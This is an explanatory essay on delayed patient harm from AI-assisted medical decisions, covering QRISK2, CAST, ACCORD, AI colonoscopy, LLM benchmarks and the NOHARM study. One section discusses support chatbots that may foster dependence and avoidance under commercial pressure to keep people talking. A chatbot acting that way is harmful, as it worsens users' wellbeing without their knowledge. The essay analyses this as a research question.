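# Whether to adopt AI-assisted medical decisions when harm may take months to appear

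## AI tools in treatment decisions, and what counts as harm without a visible error

Doctors have long used calculations to guide treatment. A standard heart-risk score, for example, uses a patient's age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits to estimate the chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and the doctor uses it to decide whether to offer a drug. Artificial intelligence (AI) programs now also mark suspicious areas on scans, estimate which hospital patients are about to deteriorate, answer questions about drugs in plain language and, in a few places, issue prescriptions. An *AI-assisted decision* is a choice about a patient's care that a clinician, a patient or an automated service makes using the output of an AI tool or predictive algorithm.

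Some mistakes in treatment decisions are obvious immediately, such as when a patient reacts badly to a drug. Others produce no visible error but cause *delayed harm*, meaning that weeks, months or years later, patients are in worse health than they would have been under a different choice. By then, few people have reason to connect the harm to the decision. A hospital considering an AI tool can therefore adopt it now and risk harm that nobody sees, or wait for evidence that may take years to arrive.

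### Four kinds of tool, and who makes the final decision

Most American doctors already use AI in some form. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians had brought at least one AI application into their practice. The more widely quoted figure of 81% includes doctors who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. Much of this use is paperwork, with 39% using AI to summarize research and standards of care and only 17% using it to assist with diagnosis. By November 2026, more than half of US physicians were using AI daily, according to a survey by the company Doximity described in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026).

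Risk calculators are the oldest tools that bear on treatment. The definition of predictive AI used by ASTP (2025), the US government's office for health technology policy, covers any use of statistics and machine learning to classify individuals or give them a risk score. The clinician decides what to do about the score, but when the score is low, the clinician may never make that decision because nobody receives an alert about the patient. According to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 70% of hospitals in a 2025 survey used predictive tools to estimate inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, and 41% used them to recommend treatments.

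Image-reading software marks features of interest on a scan, a radiologist interprets the scan, and the treating doctor chooses the treatment. In the UK, 75% of radiology departments used AI in 2025 and 58% used it to help find such features, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. AI plays a more direct part in treatment at 81% of cancer centres, where it outlines tumours and organs on a scan to show where the radiation should go, and an oncologist checks the outline. If both the software and the oncologist miss the edge of a tumour, the first sign may be a recurrence long after radiotherapy ends.

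The third kind is the large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that reads and writes free text, such as clinical notes and advice. Clinicians ask it questions much as they would ask a colleague, and they make the final decision. The most popular American service is OpenEvidence. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarizes a *JAMA* study of about 950,000 clinicians, published in October 2026. In that study, monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Of the questions, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and 13.9% diagnosis.

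Many of those users asked about specialties other than their own. Such questions made up 88% of those from emergency doctors and nurses, the highest share, and 35% in the specialty with the lowest, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), which describes the *JAMA* study. A doctor asking outside their specialty has the most to gain from the answer but is probably the least able to spot a bad one. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study measured only use, not whether the answers were right or any patient did better. In October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was still considering regulatory frameworks for medical devices that use generative AI, which includes LLMs, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

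Patients also consult LLMs, and they then make the final decision themselves. In the American Medical Association's survey, 30% of physicians thought most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said most of their patients told them so. If a patient stops taking a tablet on a chatbot's advice, the medical record may contain no mention of the chatbot.

Services that renew or issue prescriptions can leave the final decision to software. The patient answers questions, the program checks the answers against its rules, and an order goes to the pharmacy. Utah began piloting AI-supported prescribing around the start of 2026, as Stanford Medicine (2026) noted. Letting software make the final decision crosses the line between recommending an action and executing it, which Dinc and Ardic treat as critical in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*. In the applications they describe,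 AI systems gather information and do preparatory work while people keep control of final decisions and interventions. A clinician's signature is a check only if the clinician would notice a bad recommendation, but without that step the clinician has no chance to notice it.

### Worse off than what?

Whether an AI-assisted decision left a patient worse off depends on the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to her under a different decision. Let *Y*(tool) be her health a year after the AI-assisted decision, and *Y*(other) her health a year after the decision she would otherwise have received. The AI-assisted decision harmed her if *Y*(tool) is worse than *Y*(other). A decline in her health doesn't by itself show harm, because many patients decline under excellent care as their disease advances. Nobody can observe both quantities, because she receives only one of the two decisions.

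Suppose a 68-year-old woman with high blood pressure starts a drug that an AI tool suggested, and six months later a blood test shows that her kidneys filter less well. The drug may have caused the decline. But high blood pressure also damages kidneys, so they might have declined just as much without the drug, or even more, in which case the drug helped her. All three explanations fit her record equally well, and reading it more carefully will rarely show which is correct.

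The same gap in knowledge makes harm hard to notice in patients who improve. If one drug eases a man's chest pain but another would have ended it, he is worse off than he could have been, yet he probably won't complain because he feels better.

It also matters which alternative "other" refers to. For a patient at a well-staffed clinic, it may be a specialist's unaided judgment, while for someone who would otherwise wait five months for an appointment, it may be no treatment. The same advice could then harm the first patient and help the second, and some of the disagreement about medical AI comes from people picturing different alternatives.

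### Error and harm can occur separately

Here, an error is advice that was wrong given what was known at the time, for example because it contradicted the patient's record or the accepted standard of care. Harm depends on what happens to the patient, so error and harm can each occur without the other.

| | Harm present | Harm absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Error present** | A tool lists penicillin as safe for a patient whose record shows an allergy, and she collapses minutes after the first dose. | A tool gives the same advice, but the pharmacist spots the allergy and changes the drug. |
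| **Error absent** | A tool follows the guideline and suggests a third blood-pressure drug for a man of 85, who becomes unsteady and breaks a hip four months later. | A tool follows the guideline, the drug controls the patient's blood pressure, and he stays well. |

Hospitals learn about mistakes largely through incident reports, and a report needs a person who notices that something went wrong, suspects a cause and takes the time to write it down. The penicillin reaction meets all those conditions, because the error is in the chart and the harm appears within minutes. A report is less likely when the pharmacist catches the mistake, since the problem has gone away. The broken hip will be treated, but it is unlikely to prompt a report, because falls are common at 85 and a review of the prescription would show that it followed the rules.

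The cell with both error and harm also includes errors that nobody notices when they are made. Suppose a risk calculator misreads a smoker's record as a non-smoker's and puts his risk of a stroke at 6% when it should be 12%. If doctors offer a preventive drug only at 10% or above, he doesn't get it, and three years later he has a stroke that the drug would have prevented. This is a *silent error*, a wrong recommendation that triggers no alarm, complaint or incident report when it is made. Everyone can see the stroke, but it looks like the ordinary result of smoking. Incident reporting therefore works best when the error and the harm are both visible, and preferably close together in time. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of them Google employees, similarly judge in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that user complaints and sentinel events (serious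 incidents that a hospital investigates) are unlikely to be enough on their own for monitoring generative AI.

Harm without an error is harder to deal with. Guideline panels write for groups of patients and rely on trials that often leave out frail people and those with several diseases, so a recommendation that is right for the group can be wrong for a man of 85. An audit that compares a tool's advice with the guideline would still mark that advice as correct. For this reason, Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues assess safety separately from factual accuracy, examining how a person's action or inaction in response to an output might lead to harm even when the output is true. They also cite a review of more than 760 LLM evaluations, which found that researchers had concentrated on accuracy and given much less attention to safety and usefulness.

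Whether the software harmed the man depends on what his doctor would have done without it. If the doctor would have prescribed the third drug anyway, the software made no difference, and the fault lies with the guideline. If the doctor would have withheld the drug because the man was frail, the software did harm him. It is an empirical question how often doctors depart from guidelines for good reasons and how often out of habit or haste, and the answer could favour either the software or the doctors.

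### Measuring whether patients do better

Researchers use three kinds of measure, illustrated here with high blood pressure. A *patient outcome* is something that matters directly to the patient, such as a stroke, a hospital admission or death. A *surrogate measure* is a test result or count that stands in for a patient outcome, in this case the blood pressure reading, which nobody can feel. A *process measure* concerns how staff delivered care, such as whether the doctor checked the patient's blood pressure at each visit and prescribed what the guideline advises.

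Process measures are available within days and surrogates within weeks, while strokes take years to accumulate. Evaluators prefer the quick measures, which can mislead. In ALLHAT, a large American trial of blood-pressure drugs, the organizers stopped the doxazosin arm in 2000 because its patients were developing heart failure about twice as often as patients on chlorthalidone, an older drug. Average systolic pressure (the upper number of a reading) differed between the groups by only two or three points. An AI tool that steered patients towards doxazosin would have looked almost harmless if evaluators had measured only blood pressure.

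ALLHAT could reveal this because it was a *randomized trial*, a study in which chance decides who gets the treatment or, here, the tool. Because the assignment does not depend on age, wealth or how ill someone is, the two groups start out alike on average if there are enough patients, even in ways that nobody measured. The group without the tool can then serve as the missing counterfactual. Suppose 1,000 patients have doctors who use a tool, another 1,000 have doctors who do not, and after three years the groups have had 50 and 40 strokes. The best estimate is that the tool caused ten extra strokes, although nobody could say which ten of the 50. The estimate is weak, because luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in roughly three out of ten such trials of a tool that had no effect.

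Developers of risk calculators more often report the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the event above a random patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If 100 patients go on to have a stroke and 900 do not, there are 90,000 possible pairs of one patient from each group. A model with an AUC of 0.8 gives the stroke patient the higher score in 72,000 of those pairs.

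The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a fault doubles every patient's estimated risk, the order stays the same, and so does the AUC. But a woman whose real risk is 6% now has a score of 12%, which puts her over the 10% threshold for a drug she does not need. A good ranking also doesn't establish that treating the highest-ranked patients helps them. Establishing that requires comparing patients' health with and without the tool.

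### The case on each side

Those who favour early adoption can point out that patients are being harmed now by care that is late, rushed or missing. In *AI is coming for primary care*, Parduhn (2026) reports expert forecasts that AI will let primary care doctors manage more patients, or even replace those doctors. If such tools are even modestly good, every year of waiting for proof harms some people's health, and those people are as hard to identify as the victims of a silent error.

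Those who would wait can answer that a small mistake, repeated by hundreds of thousands of clinicians, could injure more people than any one bad doctor without producing a single incident report. The journalist Spichak, writing for the medical publisher JMIR, found a lack of independent evaluations and real-world data on whether the models clinicians consult improve patient outcomes. And once nearly every doctor uses a tool, few patients treated without it remain for comparison.

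## How patients can get worse over months while nothing looks wrong

Many treatments are meant to lower the chance of something that may happen years later. A patient who wrongly goes without one feels no different the next day, and often neither does a patient who wrongly starts one. Either mistake can therefore continue for a long time as part of the patient's ordinary care.

### How a wrong recommendation becomes routine

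Imagine a man of 58 who sees his GP for a check-up. The risk calculator in the practice's record system shows a low chance of a heart attack or stroke, so the GP does not offer him a statin, a drug that reduces the risk of both by lowering cholesterol. She writes "low risk, recheck in five years" in his notes. A year later he comes in about his knee and sees another doctor, who has no reason to doubt the entry and leaves the plan unchanged. Meanwhile, fatty deposits are narrowing the man's arteries without causing him any pain.

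At 62 he has a heart attack. To the hospital team it looks like the ordinary course of heart disease, so they treat him, start a statin and send him home. They have no reason to look up a four-year-old risk score. If they did, the heart attack would look like bad luck, because the score rated him low risk and a few low-risk people have heart attacks too.

An omission like this leaves less of a trace than a wrong prescription, because a pharmacist can't query a drug that nobody ordered. (NOHARM, a study of harmful advice from LLMs, counts omissions as errors too.) But a drug that a patient should not be taking can also go unnoticed if its side effects look like the disease. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) discusses the published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure. She took diltiazem, a heart drug that can make the ankles swell. For the swelling she took furosemide, which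 makes the body shed water. The furosemide worsened her low potassium, so she took potassium tablets. Doctors call such a chain a prescribing cascade. Swollen ankles are also a common sign of heart failure, so each step looked like reasonable care.

Her physician recognized the cascade, stopped the diltiazem and cut the furosemide. When Kaul and Khurshid put the case to OpenEvidence, it recommended raising the furosemide dose and adding two more drugs. Two versions of ChatGPT for medical use also missed the cascade. Nobody treated her according to these plans, so their effect on her is unknown, and one difficult case can't show how often such tools miss a cascade. Still, a doctor who had followed the advice and later found her dizzy and dehydrated would probably have blamed her age and her heart.

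### The QRISK2 error in English general practice

Many patients in England may have had an experience like the 58-year-old's. The tool was QRISK2, which uses statistics rather than modern AI to estimate a patient's heart risk over ten years. The software company TPP built it into SystmOne, a record system used in about 2,600 general practices.

The calculator could fill in its own form from the patient's record. Records store diagnoses as codes, and QRISK2 and SystmOne used different coding systems, so someone had to translate the codes. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that some codes were missing from the tool before it went into SystmOne, and that translation errors made the problem worse. If the code for a relevant illness never reaches the formula, the formula returns the risk of a healthier person. A GP who cleared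 the form and typed in the details by hand got the right score, as did anyone who used QRISK2 online, so a test of the formula by itself would have found nothing wrong.

Some of the errors dated from 2009. In *QRISK2 review process*, Geddes (2016) told GPs on behalf of NHS England, which runs the health service in England, that TPP had identified them in April 2016. On 29 April GPs learned how large the problem was and received lists of patients to check, which at first went back only to October 2015. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that, according to GP leaders, pop-up messages had been warning of possible inaccuracy for some months before that. The calculator stayed in use until May, when the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator of drugs and devices, directed TPP to disable it. The MHRA also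 said it would investigate whether the tool should have remained active for so long.

TPP had fixed the fault by 9 June, and the next day it estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 per practice. In these accounts, no doctor noticed too many heart attacks. TPP found a fault in the codes, and doctors then looked for the affected patients.

The MHRA (2016) had clinical advice that the risk to patients was low, and after the investigation it repeated that this was true of the affected population overall. That judgment had some basis, since Geddes reported tests in which the average gap between the old and new scores was relatively small, and TPP expected that most of the errors would not have changed anyone's treatment. The danger was to patients near a treatment threshold, where a small error could decide whether they got a drug. NICE, which writes treatment guidance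 for England, had recommended statins above a ten-year risk of 20% until 2014 and above 10% after that.

Neither the MHRA's statement nor the NHS England letter contains a count, or even an estimate, of the heart attacks, strokes and side effects that the wrong scores caused. The review that followed could hardly have produced one. NHS England asked GPs to look first at four groups:

- people not on statins whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more, or who had a condition that called for a statin regardless of the score
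- people not on statins whose score had risen from below 10% to between 10% and 20%
- people on statins whose score had fallen from 10% or more to below 10%
- people with untreated high blood pressure whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more

These groups make sense if the aim is to correct treatment, but the review was least likely to find the patients whom the error had already hurt most. A woman whom the calculator scored too low in 2011 might have had a heart attack in 2014. Her doctors would normally have put her on a statin and blood-pressure drugs afterwards, so she would probably fit none of the four groups. If the heart attack had killed her, she would not be on any list.

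Even for patients on the lists, it was hard to tell what the earlier score should have been. The new score used current data, so part of any rise reflected the patient's age or new illnesses and not the coding fault. For patients already on statins, the drug had lowered their cholesterol, and nobody could say what their risk would have been without it. Geddes suggested that GPs explain this to these patients and let them choose between staying on the drug and a trial period without it. Grant Ingrams, a GP on the profession's IT committee, told Pulse that there was potential harm in both directions. He asked who would be responsible if someone with a wrongly low score had since had a stroke, or if someone on an unnecessary statin had a side effect.

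The *detection delay* is the time between a tool's first harmful use and when someone establishes that it does harm. About seven years passed before TPP established that the tool was wrong. Judging by the official documents of 2016, nobody had yet established whether it did any harm, or how much.

### How 35 extra heart attacks and strokes can disappear

An example with invented numbers shows why the damage from such a fault is hard to see. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 14% risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years, but the tool shows 8%. Doctors offer a statin at 10% or above, so none of these patients gets one. A statin would have cut each patient's risk by a quarter, to 10.5%. Over the ten years, 140 of them have a heart attack or stroke. If they had all taken the statin, 105 would have, so the wrong score led to 35 extra events.

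A doctor who reviews the 140 records cannot tell which 35 patients would have avoided the event by taking a statin, because all 140 had a low score, went without the drug, and had the disease it is meant to prevent. Since the statin would have prevented one event in four, the best guess about any single patient is that the event would have happened anyway. That guess is easy to accept because it is right three times out of four.

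A practice with 20 of these patients should expect 2.8 events in ten years instead of 2.1. Nobody there can notice a difference of less than one event per decade, particularly when the doctors and patients change over that time.

The error does show up in the group as a whole. If the scores were right, about 80 of the 1,000 patients would have an event, but 140 do. Someone who kept the original scores, followed all 1,000 patients and compared the two figures would discover that the tool was wrong. In the first year, though, there might be only 14 events when the scores implied 8, and that difference could be mistaken for chance.

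A "low risk" to each patient can still add up to substantial harm. Suppose the QRISK2 fault had wrongly kept one in 40 of the 260,000 affected patients off a statin (again, an invented proportion), and that all of those patients resembled the ones in the example. Those 6,500 people would have about 230 extra heart attacks and strokes over ten years. Across 2,600 practices, that is about one extra event for every 11 practices in a decade. The true figure could be far smaller, and the fault did not run for a full ten years, but GPs would not have noticed even an increase of this size.

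### Better test results and more deaths

In the statin example, doctors see no sign that treatment is going badly, but with some treatments they see signs that it's going well even as it harms the patient. A drug can affect a patient in several ways, and a surrogate measure, such as a blood test or a heart recording, usually reflects only one of them. If the drug improves that measure but does more harm in another way, the patient's test results will improve even though her prognosis has worsened.

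People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats afterwards, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s it seemed reasonable to suppress the extra beats with drugs. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They then randomly assigned only the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed to the drug or a placebo. Judged by extra beats alone, treatment had already succeeded in all of these patients.

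The *Preliminary report* (1989) found that 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide (7.7%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that the final analysis found 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. A cardiologist with 20 such patients on the drugs would have expected one or two deaths in those ten months, instead of perhaps one without them, and neither number is unusual among people who have recently had a heart attack.

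Milder problems gave no early warning either. Fainting, chest pain, heart failure and further non-fatal heart attacks were equally common in the two groups, according to the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, and the investigators could not explain how the drugs caused the extra deaths. The trial began enrolling patients in June 1987 and stopped the two drugs in April 1989, so it took 22 months to establish the harm. By then, flecainide had been sold in the United States for about four years to treat a more dangerous rhythm disorder. The trial did not show that flecainide is harmful for everyone, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review of the evidence, argues that doctors later applied the findings too broadly, to patients quite unlike those in the trial.

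ACCORD, a trial in people with type 2 diabetes, produced a similar surprise more slowly. Earlier observational studies had linked near-normal blood sugar to a lower risk of heart disease. ACCORD randomly assigned 10,251 people with an especially high risk of heart attack or stroke to intensive or standard treatment. The intensive group aimed for a haemoglobin A1C, a measure of average blood sugar over two to three months, below 6%, as in people without diabetes. The standard group aimed for 7 to 7.9%. Intensive treatment did lower blood sugar. Half of the intensive group got below 6.4%, while half of the standard group got below 7.5%.

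NIH's *ACCORD Clinical Trial Publishes Results* (2008) reports that after an average of 3.5 years, 257 of the 5,128 people in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 of the 5,123 in the standard group. The excess deaths began to appear within one to two years. An independent safety board monitoring deaths in both groups recommended stopping, and the organizers ended intensive treatment in February 2008, 18 months early. By then, some participants had been in the trial for seven years.

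The extra deaths came to about three per 1,000 people a year. The causes of death were similar in both groups, and about half the deaths were from heart disease and strokes. No single death looked like the result of low blood sugar targets. NIH's *For Safety, NHLBI Changes Intensive Blood Sugar Treatment Strategy in Clinical Trial* (2008) notes that death rates in both groups were lower than in similar populations in other studies. A hospital that had adopted the intensive targets for everyone and compared its results with published figures would have concluded that its patients were doing well.

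It is less clear how far the result applies. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* shows that two other large trials of intensive treatment, ADVANCE and VADT, found no statistically significant change in deaths. ACCORD's blood sugar targets were also unusually low, and its patients were unusually ill. Episodes of dangerously low blood sugar were about three times as common in the intensive group and may have contributed to the deaths, but in 2008 the investigators could not identify the cause. ACCORD does establish that a lower blood sugar reading doesn't prove a patient is healthier. An AI tool that adjusts diabetes drugs can report better readings within months. Those readings also matter commercially, because Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, ties some payments to surrogate measures.

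### Finding more polyps without knowing whether it prevents cancer

The question of surrogates already arises in AI-assisted colonoscopy, one of the best-studied uses of AI in medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, small growths, some of which can become cancer. AI software marks possible polyps on the live video. The most important polyps are adenomas, which most bowel cancers develop from. Patients of doctors who find few adenomas have a higher risk of cancer later.

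In *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues summarize 44 randomized trials with more than 30,000 patients. None of the trials measured cancers or deaths from cancer, so researchers estimated both with a computer model that simulated ten years of follow-up.

| | With AI | Without AI | Source of the figures |
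|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 44.7% | 36.7% | Trials |
| Patients with an advanced growth found | 12.7% | 11.5% | Trials |
| Patients with a polyp of a type unlikely to become cancer | 34.0% | 28.8% | Trials |
| Bowel cancers per 10,000 patients in ten years | 71 | 82 | Model |
| Deaths from bowel cancer per 10,000 in ten years | 13 | 15 | Model |
| Patients per 10,000 needing follow-up colonoscopies | 3,280 | 2,645 | Model |

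The software clearly helps doctors find more polyps. Whether it prevents cancer depends on what the extra polyps would have done if left alone. Many would never have caused trouble in the patient's lifetime, and Kaul and Khurshid point out that a few cancers are so aggressive that finding them changes nothing. The benefit comes from finding growths that would have caused harm but can still be treated. The model's estimate is 11 fewer cancers per 10,000, with a range from 35 fewer to 17 more. It assumes that the old link between a doctor's adenoma detection rate and later cancers still holds when software finds the additional adenomas. That assumption could fail because a doctor who finds many adenomas unaided may be more careful in general, including with large ones, whereas the extra adenomas found by the software are mostly small.

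If the model is right, about 58 more people would need follow-up colonoscopies for each cancer avoided. Expert panels disagree about this evidence. The *BMJ* guideline *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) suggested against routine use because the burdens were likely and the benefits uncertain. The European endoscopy society's panel voted 13 to 6 in favour, giving more weight to the chance of avoiding a cancer. Both panels called their recommendations weak. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* makes no recommendation either way.

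NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (March 2026) allows English hospitals to use six of these products for four years, provided that the companies collect evidence, including on cancers that appear after a colonoscopy. The review behind that decision, *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* (Downes, Dadswell and colleagues, 2026), covered 52 studies and found no data on deaths or on cancers that appear between examinations.

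Unlike in CAST, no trial has found that patients die sooner because of the software, and the model predicts almost no change in bleeding or perforation, the main dangers of the procedure. The known harms are extra procedures and worry, apart from any loss of skill among doctors who come to rely on the software. But after 44 trials, nobody has directly measured whether patients get fewer cancers, even though preventing cancer is the reason to look for polyps.

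### AI that learns from texts and opinions

Medical LLMs have a similar gap between what developers measure and what happens to patients. Kaul and Khurshid contrast young doctors, who spend years in hospitals and see what happens to patients after treatment, with LLMs, which learn mostly from publications, guidelines and exam questions. Some LLMs also learn from real notes and scans. But the only general medical models Kaul and Khurshid found that had learned from treatments paired with patients' later health were small and processed coded health records instead of language.

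Testing has the same weakness. A recent review covered 4,609 clinical evaluations of LLMs, of which 789 nominally dealt with treatment. Kaul and Khurshid found that 702 of those 789 took guidelines or human opinion as the correct answer. Only 16 of the 4,609 were tests of treatment that used real patients' outcomes and that other researchers could reuse.

Their analysis of HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI built to test LLMs, shows why agreement with doctors can mislead. In 5,105 cases, two clinicians and the model GPT-4.1 each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. All three agreed in 3,380 cases, or 66%. In the remaining 34%, nobody had checked the answers against anything beyond the clinicians' opinions. If all three were right whenever they agreed, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66%, if it was wrong in all the remaining cases, to 100%, if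 it was right in all of them. Its measured agreement with clinicians would be the same across that range.

Drug labels cause a different problem because they can omit uses that work. A young woman with repeated inflammation of the pancreas recovered after her doctors gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug whose label does not cover that use. Kaul and Khurshid turned her case into an exam question and ran it through automated checks that other researchers had used to build a benchmark from drug labels. The checks accepted "ineffective" as the right answer, so a model would lose a mark for answering that the treatment had worked.

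None of this proves that LLMs give harmful advice. They can also learn a good deal about outcomes indirectly, from texts. For example, a model can learn from accounts of CAST that flecainide raised the death rate after heart attacks, which it could never learn from heart recordings alone. Kaul and Khurshid's complaint applies best where the texts don't cover the case, are out of date, or were written for patients with simpler conditions, as with the woman and her swollen ankles.

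Kaul and Khurshid also answer several objections. On privacy, they reply that developers already train models on sensitive patient data, and that learning about a treatment requires information about groups more than about individuals. They concede that most health databases are not ready for large-scale training, and since most of the usable data is text, they ask only for a gradual shift over some years. They accept the objection that usable medical AI must currently conform to guidelines and medical consensus, but they want AI to help settle medical controversies instead of repeating them. They also argue that attention to treatment outcomes would not devalue useful work such as note-taking and diagnosis, since laboratory research survived when medicine turned towards patient outcomes in the 1990s.

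The hardest objection is that the outcome data may be biased. Randomized trials can be small, lose participants or exclude typical patients, and they measure average effects. Kaul and Khurshid think researchers can correct for much of this. But they would train models mainly on ordinary health records, where doctors chose the treatments and may have given the stricter one to healthier patients. Such data can mislead: observational studies had pointed towards the blood sugar levels that the ACCORD trial later found dangerous to aim for. As a safeguard, Kaul and Khurshid propose testing whether the trained model can predict the results of randomized trials. A model that had picked up the same error about blood sugar should fail that test, provided that someone has run the relevant trial and the model's training data didn't include the result.

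### Slow psychological harm from chatbots

Unlike blood sugar readings or polyp counts, emotional support from a chatbot may leave no record outside the conversation. Suppose a woman with social anxiety asks a chatbot most evenings whether it's all right to stay home. Each reply is kind, and none is dangerous. Six months later she hardly goes out. The replies may have made her worse, since avoiding what one fears tends to keep anxiety going, but anxiety often worsens without a chatbot too.

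Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, argue that more attention should go to the harm chatbots might do over weeks and months by making users dependent, crowding out their relationships, encouraging avoidance or strengthening distorted beliefs. Developers' safety systems mainly screen for suicide, self-harm and other emergencies, and a filter that examines one message at a time would miss a pattern that appears only across several messages. They also suspect that commercial pressure to keep people talking works against good therapy, which sometimes requires disagreement.

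The mechanism is plausible, but most of the argument is conjecture. Williams and colleagues point to public cases, some now in court, in which conversations with AI allegedly contributed to suicide, self-harm or psychosis. But most people who use a chatbot for support never reach such a crisis, and we can't tell from these cases how the rest fare over six months. For gradual decline, they offer reasoning from how therapy works, a comparison with social media and some early methods for spotting harmful patterns across conversations, but they do not measure how many users become worse off than they would otherwise have been.

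Researchers have begun to measure some of the relevant outcomes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describe a study by OpenAI and MIT that tracked loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The study randomly assigned participants to use text or voice, and to talk about personal matters or other things. It can show whether one way of using a chatbot is worse than another, but not whether people would be better off without one, because every group used a chatbot. The participants were also paid volunteers, not patients seeking therapy.

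Finding that the heaviest users are the loneliest wouldn't settle whether chatbots harm them, since lonely people may turn to chatbots more. For some of them, the alternative to a chatbot is a long wait for a therapist, or nobody. But Williams and colleagues also note that systematic monitoring of users' psychological health, beyond acute crises, is rare. A lack of reported slow harm is therefore poor evidence that chatbots aren't causing it.

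## Whether doctors and patients notice a wrong recommendation

The usual safeguard against bad AI advice is a clinician who reviews it before it affects the patient. To stop a wrong recommendation, she has to see it, suspect an error, have the time and knowledge to check it, and override it. If she manages each step 90% of the time, she stops about 66% of wrong recommendations (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If she manages each step 80% of the time, she stops about 41%.

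### How each step can fail

Some errors produce nothing for the clinician to check. For example, when polyp software misses a growth, it draws no box around it. When a system does produce text, a busy clinician may skim it for the one line she needs.

A clinician will suspect a recommendation only if it looks wrong. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) describes an LLM in Kenyan clinics that read the note "FGC", meaning "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Any clinician there would spot that error. The same LLM flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal without accounting for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. That mistake is much easier to accept because it sounds like ordinary caution.

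*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), describes *automation bias* as the tendency to defer to an automated suggestion even when it is incorrect. If a tool is right 97 times in 100, even a diligent clinician who checks every answer does 97 checks that change nothing to catch three errors, and she will be tempted to stop. A more accurate tool can therefore be harder to supervise, though patients may still be better off because it makes fewer errors.

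Checking a recommendation takes knowledge as well as time, and many clinicians consult LLMs about specialties other than their own. Even people with the right training may disagree. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, asked ten annotators with clinical backgrounds to rate the same 50 errors by AI systems. Their agreement on whether an error could do at least moderate harm was 0.16, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

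A clinician who distrusts the advice has to choose something else and may have to defend that choice. Clinicians also override good advice. In the trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Kenyan clinicians fully followed only 195 of 1,000 alerts that experts reviewed, though the experts rated most of the advice safe.

### Why a missing recommendation is harder to notice

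A doctor can check each recommendation on a list of five, but to notice that a sixth is missing, she has to work out the full list herself, which is what she wanted the tool to do.

The NOHARM study measured how often such gaps could hurt patients. The researchers built 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care in 2023 and 2024. They altered the details so that nobody could recognize the patients. Eight LLMs then proposed good and bad options for each case, including tests, drugs, referrals and follow-up. The researchers merged duplicates, leaving 4,249 options.

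Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every option from 1 to 9. The highest ratings were for actions that could cause severe harm if left out, and the lowest were for actions that could cause severe harm if carried out. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed. Each case also had ten variants with changed details that should not affect the advice, which brought the test to 1,100 tasks. Another LLM compared each system's written advice with the ratings, and its judgments matched physicians' judgments about as well as physicians' matched one another's.

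One case concerned a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next infusion more slowly, with drugs to prevent a reaction and checks every 15 minutes. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the infusion, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini's plan is the dangerous one, but a GP might well find it convincing because it is detailed and includes many precautions.

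The latest version of the study covers 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. In an earlier version, which covered 31 LLMs, these figures were 22.2% of cases and 76.6% of errors. The clinical tools did better than the general LLMs.

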